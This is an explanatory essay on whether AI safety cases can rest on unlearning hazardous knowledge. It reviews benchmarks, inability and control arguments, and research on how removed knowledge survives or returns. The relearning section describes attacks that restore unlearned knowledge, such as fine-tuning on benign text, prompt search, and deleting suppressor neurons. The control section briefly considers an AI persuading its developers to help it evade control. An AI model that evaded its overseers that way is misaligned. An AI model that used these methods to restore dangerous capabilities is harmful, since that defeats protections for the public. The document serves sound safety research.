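# Can a safety case rest on removing hazardous knowledge from a language model?

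## What a safety case based on missing knowledge has to show

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for making a trained AI model lose chosen knowledge without retraining it from the start. These methods often leave the knowledge inside the model and only make it hard to reach, and a little further training can then bring it back. Unlearning began as a privacy technique, but more recently some researchers and policymakers have looked to it for safety. They reason that if a language model has no useful knowledge about making a pathogen or attacking a power grid, nobody can misuse it for either, however they word the request. A developer making this argument wants a regulator to accept that the model cannot do these things. How much of the argument can rest on unlearning depends first on exactly what the developer is claiming.

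### How knowledge gets in, and what it means to take it out

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next word better. The model learns facts through this process rather than having them entered one at a time, so a model that has become good at predicting virology papers has also learned virology. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn the network into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Anyone else who can change the weights can also fine-tune the model for other purposes.

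*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find the numbers in such a network that hold one training document and cut them out. The reliable way to remove the document is to train a new model without it, which for a large model is often prohibitively expensive. The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, and many machine-learning researchers think it also covers models trained on those data, though this reading is still disputed. Training a new model for each request would be impractical, so these researchers looked for shortcuts, and their search gave rise to unlearning.

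The move to safety changed the task more than the shared name suggests. A privacy request names a record, whereas a safety request names a subject, such as the engineering of viruses, and nobody has a list of every sentence that bears on it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, put the aim as unlearning "an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". In practice the developer assembles two collections of text. The forget set holds samples of what should go; for biology, Li and colleagues used research papers from the PubMed database. The retain set holds text on which performance should stay as it was, and here they used Wikipedia articles, because retain texts too close to the forbidden subject tended to teach it back. Training then minimises a sum of two penalties,

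L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where the first term is large while the model still processes the forget set as it used to, the second grows as its handling of the retain set drifts from the original, and α sets how much the developer cares about the drift. The border between the two sets is never clean. In their experiments the model kept its college biology and lost much of its introductory virology.

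From here on, suppression means making knowledge hard to reach while it stays in the weights, and removal means leaving no usable trace of it there. Researchers have since given the phrase "no usable trace" a formal meaning. Bogen and colleagues use the terms differently, applying removal to training data and suppression to the model's outputs.

To measure progress, Li and colleagues built WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark*, as published in 2024, has 3,668 questions, down from 4,157 in an early version. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The experts who wrote the questions covered precursors to dangerous knowledge, its components and closely related topics, and removed anything sensitive or under export control. This makes the set safe to publish, but it also means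 that WMDP does not test the dangerous knowledge itself. There is some evidence that it is a good proxy in biology. Li and colleagues privately tested two models on 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive, and the scores were close to those on the public questions both before and after unlearning. They report no such check for chemistry or computer security.

In the early version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Yi-34B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain). Its score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. According to Li and colleagues, a low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but a high score does not prove danger, since a model may know the pieces and be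 unable to put them in order. (They wrote that in 2024, and models reason far better now.) After unlearning, however, a model may also score low because the knowledge is still there but fails to reach the output, and the score alone is not enough to determine whether the knowledge is gone.

### Safety cases and the argument from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965; car makers, hospitals and the builders of tall buildings have since adopted it. Interest among AI developers dates mostly from 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute researches them.

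*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked template for a safety case about cyberattacks. Its top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. To support this claim, the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the developer tests the model on proxy tasks, such as hacking puzzles, and reports the results. Each proxy needs a supporting claim that explains why it is a fair substitute. The template also has a place to list defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail, so that reviewers can find them.

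In this form, a WMDP score of 31% supports the claim "the model cannot help build a weapon" only if the questions cover the knowledge that matters, the score reflects what the weights hold, and nobody is going to change the weights. The last two assumptions are fairly safe for a model that never learned the subject, but they are most of what is in question for an unlearned model. Feakins and colleagues criticize Goemans and colleagues for resting a claim directly on evidence in one place, with no argument in between. A safety case that goes straight from a benchmark score to "cannot" would have the same flaw.

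An inability argument is the part of a safety case in which the developer maintains that the model cannot do the harmful thing, whatever anyone asks of it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain it with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, which is inability, or because the robber is in jail, which they call control. Their standard inability argument runs as follows:

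1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, works out how users or the system itself could cause a catastrophe if there were no restrictions at all, as if the developer had published the weights.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has fine-tuned it to succeed.
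4. Fine-tuning is a reliable way of drawing out what the system can do.
5. The system will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, for as long as the deployment lasts.
6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the people it stands in for.

Most early thinking about frontier AI relied on inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), for example, sketches a case that rests on the system being too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried, and defines this with a list of capability red lines. Clymer and colleagues rate the tests behind such arguments as potentially strong evidence that scales poorly to more capable models, because a model able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Removing hazardous knowledge is appealing because it could extend the inability argument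 to models that are otherwise very capable.

Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning under control, in an appendix, though it might seem to belong under inability. They ask the developer to erase dangerous facts, either by filtering the training data or by unlearning afterwards, and then to keep checking whether the facts have come back by fine-tuning the model on related questions and answers. If they have, the developer resets the system's memory or erases them again. This check is stricter than it sounds, because fine-tuning could bring out facts that were only suppressed on the first day, before the model had learned anything new. The procedure also assumes that the developer still holds the model, since the developer can't erase facts again from a copy on someone else's disk. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a precondition of every control argument.

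They rate the argument's maximum strength "weak - moderate" in their text and "moderate" in the label beside it. On their scale, a weak argument can only supplement stronger ones, while a moderate one can bring risk down to an acceptable level when combined with other moderate arguments. They give this rating because many ways of evading control require no special facts. An AI system might persuade its developers to help it, and it would be hard to make the system unlearn persuasion without damaging its general reasoning. This reasoning concerns an AI system working against its developers, and it applies only partly to a person seeking help with a weapon, where particular facts matter more. They also give unlearning their top rating for scalability, because some plans are impossible without particular facts, however clever the system is. Attacking a server, for instance, may require knowing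 something about its operating system.

### Five claims that sound alike

"We removed the knowledge" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them may be worthless for the next. In rough order of strength, a developer might claim:

1. *Silence when asked.* A user puts the question plainly and the model does not give the answer.
2. *Silence under any prompt.* No wording, however contrived, brings the answer out of the weights.
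3. *Resistance within a budget.* An attacker who retrains the model with a stated amount of data, compute and skill does not get the knowledge back.
4. *No head start.* Getting the knowledge back costs as much as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.
5. *No help to the user.* A person who has the model, along with documents and tools, gets no closer to the harm than the same person without the model.

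A benchmark run is decent evidence that a model won't reveal hazardous knowledge when asked for it, but weak evidence that no prompt can elicit that knowledge, because the second claim covers every possible input. Testers can support that claim only by searching hard for a prompt that works and failing to find one.

A claim of resistance means nothing without an attack budget, which is the data, compute and skill an attacker is assumed to have. The budget should specify how many training examples the attacker has, whether they are about the hazardous subject or something harmless, how many hours the attack runs on how many chips, and how many recipes the attacker tries. Li and colleagues state their budget plainly, though for an attack by prompt. An automated search for a prompt that would extract the answer failed after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a single A100 chip, but succeeded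 against the original model in under 50 steps. This was a narrow test, with one question from biology and one from computer security. The right budget also depends on who might attack, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to say who the malicious actors might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to succeed.

Showing that an unlearned model has no head start over a model that never learned the subject is different from showing that it resists an attacker with a fixed budget, and neither claim implies the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that never learned the subject needs 10,000 documents to learn it, while the unlearned model needs only 100. The developer can truthfully claim resistance against an attacker with 50 documents, even though the unlearned model has a very large head start. Now suppose both models need 200 documents. The unlearned model has no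 head start, but an attacker with 1,000 documents still succeeds. A developer who shows that there is no head start therefore still has to argue that teaching the subject to a model that never learned it takes substantial resources.

The claim that nobody gains any help from the model is different in kind, because it is about the people using the model rather than its weights. Suppose two people have the same weights. The first has no training and no documents. The second already has a recipe from elsewhere and is stuck on a step, which the model explains (Bogen and colleagues use nearly this example). The claim can be true for the first person and false for the second. It can also become false if someone connects the unchanged model to a better search tool. Testing the claim requires experiments with people, which Goemans and colleagues call human uplift experiments, and inspecting the network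 cannot settle it. Removing knowledge from the model can take away at most one of the sources of help.

### Which claim goes with which setting

What a developer needs to show depends on what an attacker can touch.

| Setting | What an attacker can change | What the developer can still do | What the case needs from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed access | The prompt | Filter, monitor, withdraw the model | No prompt brings the knowledge out |
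| Fine-tuning service | The prompt, and the weights by way of submitted training data | Screen the data, limit the training, unlearn again before serving | Retraining within the service's limits fails |
| Stolen weights | Everything, in a few hands | Very little | Retraining fails at the budget of a capable thief |
| Open weights | Everything, in anyone's hands, for good | Nothing about copies already downloaded | Retraining fails at the largest plausible budget, with no head start as the standard to aim for |

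Li and colleagues designed their method for closed models. They envision a customer fine-tuning a model through the provider's service, possibly with bad intent, and the provider then unlearning the hazardous material before the customer can use the model. They state that their method does not stop people from relearning the material in models whose weights are public. A developer who cites their results to support an open release is therefore using evidence gathered for another purpose.

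Anyone who steals a closed model's weights can retrain them, just as they could if the model had been released openly. A safety case for closed access that claims only that the model won't reveal hazardous knowledge under any prompt therefore also needs an argument that nobody will steal the weights. If that argument is weak, the case must also support the claims about retraining. A case for open release always needs those claims, because outsiders have the weights from the start. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively take an open system offline once others have copied it, and that its safety case may need more foresight for that reason. The retraining budget it assumes for an attacker has to account for cheaper hardware and better methods in later years, for as long as anyone would still want the model.

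People who are not attackers also change a model's weights. They often fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which such fine-tuning undid unlearning. It recommends judging a removal method on the model as delivered, after all the training that follows unlearning. Users also compress models to run them on cheaper machines, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under compression to 4 bits. It presents this as a warning to anyone relying on unlearning for safety certification.

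The way a network stores knowledge also matters more when an attacker can retrain it. Networks often store the same knowledge in several parts, any few of which are enough to produce the answer. If a developer blocks every route from those parts to the output, the model behaves as if the knowledge were gone for as long as the weights stay fixed. (If one route is still open, an unusual prompt may find it, so redundancy matters even under closed access.) An attacker who can change the weights doesn't have to teach the subject again and only has to reopen one route to one surviving copy. That makes success on a small budget more likely, which threatens the claim of resistance. A model that never learned the subject has no such copy, so the claim that there is no head start fails almost by definition.

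Some evidence suggests that unlearning can leave hazardous knowledge in a model's weights. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which unlearned hazardous knowledge returned after fine-tuning on a small amount of benign, unrelated text. Text with no virology in it cannot teach virology, so if the model answers virology questions after such fine-tuning, most of what it needed was still in the weights after unlearning.

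### If the knowledge really were gone

Barez et al. and Bogen et al. both argue that even if a method removed every trace of hazardous knowledge, it would not by itself make a model safe, because removing knowledge and securing safe behaviour are different goals.

Bogen and colleagues start from the fact that these models generalise. One of their examples comes from copyright. The makers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data held no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures included personal photographs in which he appears, such as some from Disney World. Bogen and colleagues also point out that one can work out the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high-school curriculum, and that removing high-school chemistry from a general-purpose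 assistant would be far too broad. Users can also supply the missing facts by pasting a document into the prompt, and the model may then reason about them as if nobody had removed anything.

Barez and colleagues describe the same worry by distinguishing knowledge from capability. They treat knowledge as fairly local, such as a fact or a pattern, and capability as the result of combining many such pieces. A model may therefore rebuild a forbidden ability, such as exploiting a software flaw, from basic programming concepts that everyone wanted to keep. Their paper is a review and the example is hypothetical, but the argument grows stronger as models reason better, and it holds even if removal succeeds. A model that never learned the forbidden subject could rebuild the ability in the same way, so an unlearned model might have no advantage over that model and still help the user.

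How much this matters depends on how much of a dangerous ability consists of facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning. Clymer and colleagues' remark about the server's operating system is a counterpoint here, because it shows that there are some facts a model has to have. The share surely differs by field. Li and colleagues regard computer security as so dual-use that unlearning it may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and they did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Biology looks like a better candidate for unlearning, since the details of a protocol can decide whether an experiment works, but that is a guess about where the difficulty lies, and none of these papers measures it.

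Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. A model that doesn't know about software vulnerabilities may miss them in code it writes or reviews, and Barez and colleagues warn that safeguards may need some of the knowledge a developer wants to remove. Bogen and colleagues make a similar point about filters, which have to recognise a subject to block it. Removal also withholds knowledge from everyone, regardless of who is asking. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question is reasonable from a vaccine researcher but worrying from somebody else, and a model that has unlearned the answer can't give it to either of them.

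The usual reply is that no serious proposal relies on removal alone. Li and colleagues call it one piece of a larger solution. They would give the public the unlearned model and approved researchers the full one, and they want companies that synthesise DNA to screen every order. Wybitul proposes that providers check credentials before releasing sensitive answers, though this exists only as a design. Barez and colleagues themselves end up close to this position, treating unlearning as one component of a broader framework. So do Bogen and colleagues, who add that policymakers should expect reasonable efforts from unlearning but no guarantees.

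Treating removal as one of several safeguards works well for a closed model. A filter, a refusal and a gap in the model's knowledge can each catch what the others miss, so even weak evidence for removal counts for something. The argument weakens as access to the weights widens. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the provider's filters and identity checks. Refusals come from fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can remove them. If the same few hours of fine-tuning also restore the knowledge, the developer has counted one safeguard as two.

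After a model is downloaded, the only protections left are whatever the developer did beforehand and safeguards outside the model, such as the screening of DNA orders. Feakins and colleagues make a related, broader criticism of AI safety cases. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." One such decision they mention for AI is changing how a model is pretrained to limit what it can do with dangerous weapons. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that frontier developers increasingly filter their pretraining data, and that models that never learned the dangerous material resist fine-tuning better than models made to unlearn it.

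## Why knowledge survives removal from a trained model

Knowledge can survive unlearning partly because a language model doesn't store each fact in one place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes individual facts as entangled with much else the model has learned, so that changing one can disturb others. Several parts of the model can also hold the same knowledge. A developer can damage some of those parts, see that the model no longer produces the knowledge, and wrongly conclude that it is gone.

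Unlearned knowledge can also return for reasons other than surviving copies. It may be intact in one place but blocked. The attacker's data may teach it again, or the model may work it out from knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Some of the best-known experiments fit more than one of these explanations.

### How a network adds up an answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier words to the current one, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each word. Every component adds its output to a running total. The model turns the final total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next word, and the word with the highest score is the most likely output. Because the outputs are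 added together, many components can raise the same word's score at once.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied factual recall in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each component added directly to the score of the right answer and found four mechanisms. Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome, even when the question is about something else. Others attend to the word "country" and raise the scores of many countries, without raising the right one more than the rest. A third group does both, and the MLPs also raise the scores of many countries. Italy scores highest because all four mechanisms raise its score, though most of them could not produce the right answer alone.

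An analogy is a test for whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is above zero only for multiples of 6, even though neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

This is good evidence that many weak contributions make up an answer, but weaker evidence that the model holds spare copies of a fact. Chughtai and colleagues require the contributions to differ in kind and explicitly exclude two identical components. The heads that raise the score of every country don't hold the fact about the Colosseum. Deleting them might stop the model from answering "Italy" without removing what it knows about the Colosseum.

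In a toy example of redundancy, simpler than any real network, ten components each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is above 5.

| Change to the network | Total | Does the model answer? | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Delete four components | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Delete six components | 4 | No | 4 |
| Delete six, then scale the other four by 1.3 | 5.2 | Yes | 4 |
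| Add a suppressor of −7 | 3 | No | 10 |
| Add the suppressor, then scale all ten by 1.3 | 6 | Yes | 10 |

No single component is necessary, and deleting four makes no difference a user could see. Deleting six stops the model from answering, but strengthening the remaining components by 30% brings the answer back. A suppressor also stops the model from answering, without removing anything, and the same 30% boost reverses its effect. A tester who sees only that the answer returns therefore can't tell whether the network had components deleted or a suppressor added.

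Now suppose the developer searches for the ten components and finds each with independent probability 0.9. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance of finding at least five, which is enough to silence the model, is above 99.9%. The developer will almost always pass a test that only asks the question, and will have removed everything about one time in three. (Real search methods probably miss components for shared reasons, so these figures shouldn't be read as estimates of anything.)

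Incomplete removal still makes an attack harder. With k copies left, an attacker has to scale them by more than 5/k, which is 1.25 for four copies and 5 for one. That could be enough to claim that the model resists attacks within a stated budget, but not that the attacker has no head start.

### Disabling a layer

If networks store knowledge redundantly, disabling one component should do less damage than its normal contribution suggests. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Hydra Effect* by giving a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer's attention or MLP at a time by replacing its output with the output it had produced on other prompts. They then compared how much each later layer added to the score of the original answer in the altered and intact networks.

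In one example, McGrath and colleagues disabled the attention heads in layer 18, and the contribution of the attention heads in layer 20 grew. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They had not retrained the model in between, so the backup was already in the weights, and it became active within a single run.

Compensation was strongest across the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the score lost by disabling a layer. Past layer 13, the restoration was always partial on average. The 70% also combines two effects. Some late MLPs normally lower the leading answer's score, and they lower it less when the score is already lower. Attention heads also take over from disabled attention heads, and only this second effect looks like a spare copy. The MLP effect accounts for a growing share of the response as one disables deeper layers, and for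 nearly all of it at layer 23 of 32.

The effect appeared even though DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors backups. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused the effect, but ordinary training can evidently produce backups without it, though McGrath and colleagues could only conjecture why.

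A component may contribute little until another one is disabled, which makes knowledge harder to remove. A search of the intact network would rank such a component as unimportant. Disabling components one at a time can also mislead, since a small drop in performance may mean either that the component doesn't matter or that another has compensated for it. The experiment used whole layers and short factual prompts, in a model that is small and old by current standards, and it didn't directly test what happens when somebody trains the weights afterwards.

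### Locating a fact and editing it

One might still hope to find out where a fact is and delete it there. The usual tool is causal tracing. A researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that it no longer gives the right answer, and then copies one layer's undisturbed output back in. With "The Space Needle is in the city of", for instance, the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect of a layer is

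p(answer | noised subject, layer restored) − p(answer | noised subject),

and a large value means that this layer's output carries information about the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether those layers are also the best ones to edit in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they edited one layer at a time with ROME, a method that rewrites an MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse when tracing had found more of the fact there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the tracing results and editing success were unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

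Hase and colleagues found that ROME averaged over 96% success at every layer they tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried four editing methods on five editing problems, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

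They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit elsewhere can override information that has built up over several layers. This is a hypothesis, and it supports redundancy only indirectly. Tracing finds the intermediate results that carry a fact while the model runs, which may not be the same as finding the weights that store it. Either way, a developer who changes the model's answer by editing a layer hasn't shown that the fact was in that layer, or that it is gone from the others.

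Practice seems to have changed little. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) still describes causal tracing as the typical way to choose where to edit or unlearn. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) reached a conclusion close to that of Hase and colleagues in a much more controlled setting. They trained a model of 31 million parameters from scratch only on invented facts, with up to 120,000 subjects and six attributes each, so they knew exactly what it had learned and from what text. Editing only some layers often worked better than editing all of them, so the location mattered, but activation patching, which includes causal tracing, was of limited use for choosing the layers.

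Other work finds good layers by trial. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, reports that intervening in middle to later layers was particularly effective. This too shows only where changes alter the output. The difficulty also grows with the size of the target, which matters for a subject as large as virus engineering. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) finds that editing methods fall short even when the aim is to forget everything about one person, partly because separate edits for separate questions end up inconsistent with each other.

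None of these studies could check an unlearning method against the location of the knowledge, because nobody knew where it was. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used several unlearning methods to make the models forget three of the groups, and looked at which weights changed.

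Precision here is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the right set changed more significantly than one from outside it, so a method that targeted weights at random would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the strongest of the ordinary methods, scored 0.515. A comparison method that was given the location of the right weights scored 0.915. Judged by the model's answers alone, SimNPO made the model forget the addresses nearly as well as the comparison method.

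Boglioni and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that successful unlearning doesn't depend on changing the parameters that localisation identifies. Together, these results make it hard to treat a model's failure to produce the knowledge as evidence that the developer changed the right weights. It is less clear whether changing the right weights would be enough to prevent recovery. When Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the details through further training, the method that was told where the knowledge was stored leaked the fewest email addresses but did no better than SimNPO on phone and licence numbers. The setting is also artificial, since ordinary training does not confine knowledge to a chosen 5% of the weights.

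### Concepts that return after pruning

A more drastic approach is to cut out every neuron that responds to a concept. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using three small language models that they had trained to pick out names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how strongly each responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the original task.

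Pruning cut the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915, and eight brought it to 0.928. The last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names before pruning, but after retraining a layer two places earlier did. Neurons that took up the concept tended to have responded to something similar before. For example, one that had been active on words like "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" after retraining.

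Redundancy may partly explain this recovery, but the experiment's design can't establish that. Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the same kind of labelled text that had first taught them the task, with thousands of place names marked. A network with no trace of the concept left might have learned it again from those labels. For comparison, they also pruned random neurons in DistilGPT2, and it recovered more slowly than after the supposed concept neurons were pruned. But random pruning also did more damage (F1 fell to 0.219, against 0.385), which casts some doubt on how well the ranking had found the concept.

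The neurons that had already responded to similar words may not have held the concept of a place name before pruning, but they seem to have been close enough to learn it quickly. Such neurons are nearly as useful to an attacker as a spare copy of the concept, and they may be worse for a developer because a search for the forbidden knowledge would be unlikely to flag them.

### Knowledge behind a suppressor

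In the toy example, a suppressor of −7 silenced the model while leaving all ten copies intact. Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to count letters in artificial strings, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some experiments, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could therefore get the new answer by counting *a* as before and adding 1, and it appears to have done so.

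After fine-tuning, the model no longer gave the count of *a* when asked. Jain and colleagues then searched for neurons whose deletion would restore this ability. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, which keeps adjustments to the weights small. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, could also still recover the old count. They call what fine-tuning added a wrapper. Fine-tuning with larger adjustments sometimes damaged the old ability, so a wrapper is common but not inevitable.

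They tested the same idea with models that wrote short children's stories. They taught the models to write plot twists, then fine-tuned them in six ways to stop. They also trained a control model that had never seen a twist. Only two of the six fine-tuned models wrote twists as rarely as the control, in 12% of stories, so these two give the fairest comparison. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the two models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the two models were at 69% and 81%, and the control was at 44%. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

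This experiment is more informative than most because it has a control. Every model was trained on the same new stories, so the stories alone can't explain the early gap between the models. The gap has to come from something that the earlier fine-tuning left in place. The experiment doesn't show whether that was one intact ability behind a wrapper or several partial copies.

Unlearning methods can produce suppressors too. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made a model with 3 billion parameters from the Llama family forget facts about celebrities, using several standard methods. For each neuron they computed an attribution score,

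A = h × ∂P(answer | question)/∂h,

where h is the neuron's activity and the second factor is how fast the probability of the answer changes with it. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it works against it. If unlearning erased facts, the positive scores should shrink. For most methods the negative scores grew by considerably more than the positive ones shrank. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible spurious unlearning neurons.

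Attribution scores only describe how the output responds to small changes, so on their own they are suggestive. Yang and colleagues got stronger evidence from an intervention. They added a penalty for creating new negative influence to one of the standard methods, then retrained the model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the others. Accuracy on those other facts rose from zero to 48% without the penalty, and to 15% with it. In a model from the Qwen family, the corresponding figures were 28% and 5%. Blocking the suppressors made the forgetting last better, so they had probably caused much of the forgetting under the standard method, although some answers still came back with the penalty.

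Suppression can be very shallow. Iofinova and Alistarh cite work by Hong and colleagues in which fine-tuning for unlearning often merely suppressed the answer in the last layer. Suppression can also coexist with redundancy, because identifying what suppresses an answer doesn't show how many copies of it the model holds.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes intervening earlier, where the model looks up a fact, because anything left in the model's internal activity may be readable in another way.

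### Reteaching and reconstruction

An attacker who retrains a model on virology papers may be teaching it virology again, so its performance afterward is weak evidence of how well the developer removed the subject. A tester can reduce this problem by retraining on text that contains none of the removed facts, and can avoid it by testing the model without changing its weights.

In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied six unlearning methods to three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. To find which words in a question mattered most to the original model's correct answer, they removed each word and measured how far the answer's probability fell. Unlearned models that had lost an answer depended less on those words. Adding an instruction to focus on those words brought back 51% of the forgotten answers about recent news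 and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books, averaged over the six methods.

The added instruction only repeats words from the question, and nobody changed the weights, so the attacker didn't teach the model anything. Many of the answers are also hard to deduce from general knowledge, such as the exact pay rise that Scottish nurses accepted in 2023. Some of the knowledge must therefore have remained in the network. The percentages are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues used the original model to choose the words and tried many combinations of them. Their figures on WMDP were also high, but with only four options per question, repeated attempts will sometimes succeed by luck.

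A model can also reconstruct an answer it no longer stores, using knowledge that the developer kept. Suppose a developer removes every trace of the fact that Clara is Ben's aunt. If the model retains the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Clara is Anna's sister, it can still derive the removed fact. The attacker may need to ask in several steps, but doesn't have to repair anything in the network.

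Barez and colleagues worry that a model could rebuild a removed ability, which it would do by deducing the missing facts from what it still knows. They add that a model that has lost one synthesis route might arrive at another that is harder to detect. Iofinova and Alistarh cite an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave models new facts with deep logical relationships. The unlearning methods that Wu and colleagues tried either failed to remove implied facts or destroyed unrelated ones. This is to be expected, because preventing a deduction requires removing at least one of its premises, and the premises may be facts that everybody wants the model to know.

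### Telling the explanations apart

The mechanisms predict different things, at least in simple cases.

| Explanation | What unlearning leaves in the weights | What a tester should see |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant storage | Some of several copies | In the original model, disabling either of two groups of components changes little, but disabling both silences it |
| Suppression | The knowledge, plus something that works against it | Deleting components that unlearning added or changed brings the answer back without training |
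| Reteaching | Nothing that helps | A comparable model that never learned the subject catches up equally fast on the same data |
| Reconstruction | The premises, without a stored conclusion | A model that learned only the premises also gets the answer, and arbitrary facts such as phone numbers stay lost |

The most direct test of redundancy is to disable several components at once. In the toy example, deleting components 1 to 4 leaves a total of 6, as does deleting components 5 to 8, and the model still answers in both cases. Deleting all eight leaves 2, and the model stops answering. If the network had only one store, deleting that store would be enough to stop the answer, and deleting anything else would have no effect. A tester can run this on the original model, before any unlearning, so that suppressors added later can't affect the result. The difficulty is the number of combinations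 to try in a network with thousands of components. McGrath and colleagues disabled layers one at a time and left experiments with several at once to others.

McGrath and colleagues found MLPs that lower the leading answer's score in an ordinary model, so deleting components can raise an answer's score even when unlearning added no suppressor. Testers looking for suppression therefore have to compare the unlearned model with the original and focus on what changed between them. Failing to recover an answer by deleting components doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a suppressor may be spread too thinly across the network to cut out.

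Reconstruction is easiest to rule out with facts that can't be inferred from anything else. Boglioni and colleagues included driver's licence numbers, which a model can't work out by reasoning. A model might sometimes guess an email address from a person's name, so some of the leaks they counted could be guesses, though they don't separate these out. Hazardous knowledge probably includes both facts that can be inferred and facts that can't, so a developer who tests only one sort may misjudge the other.

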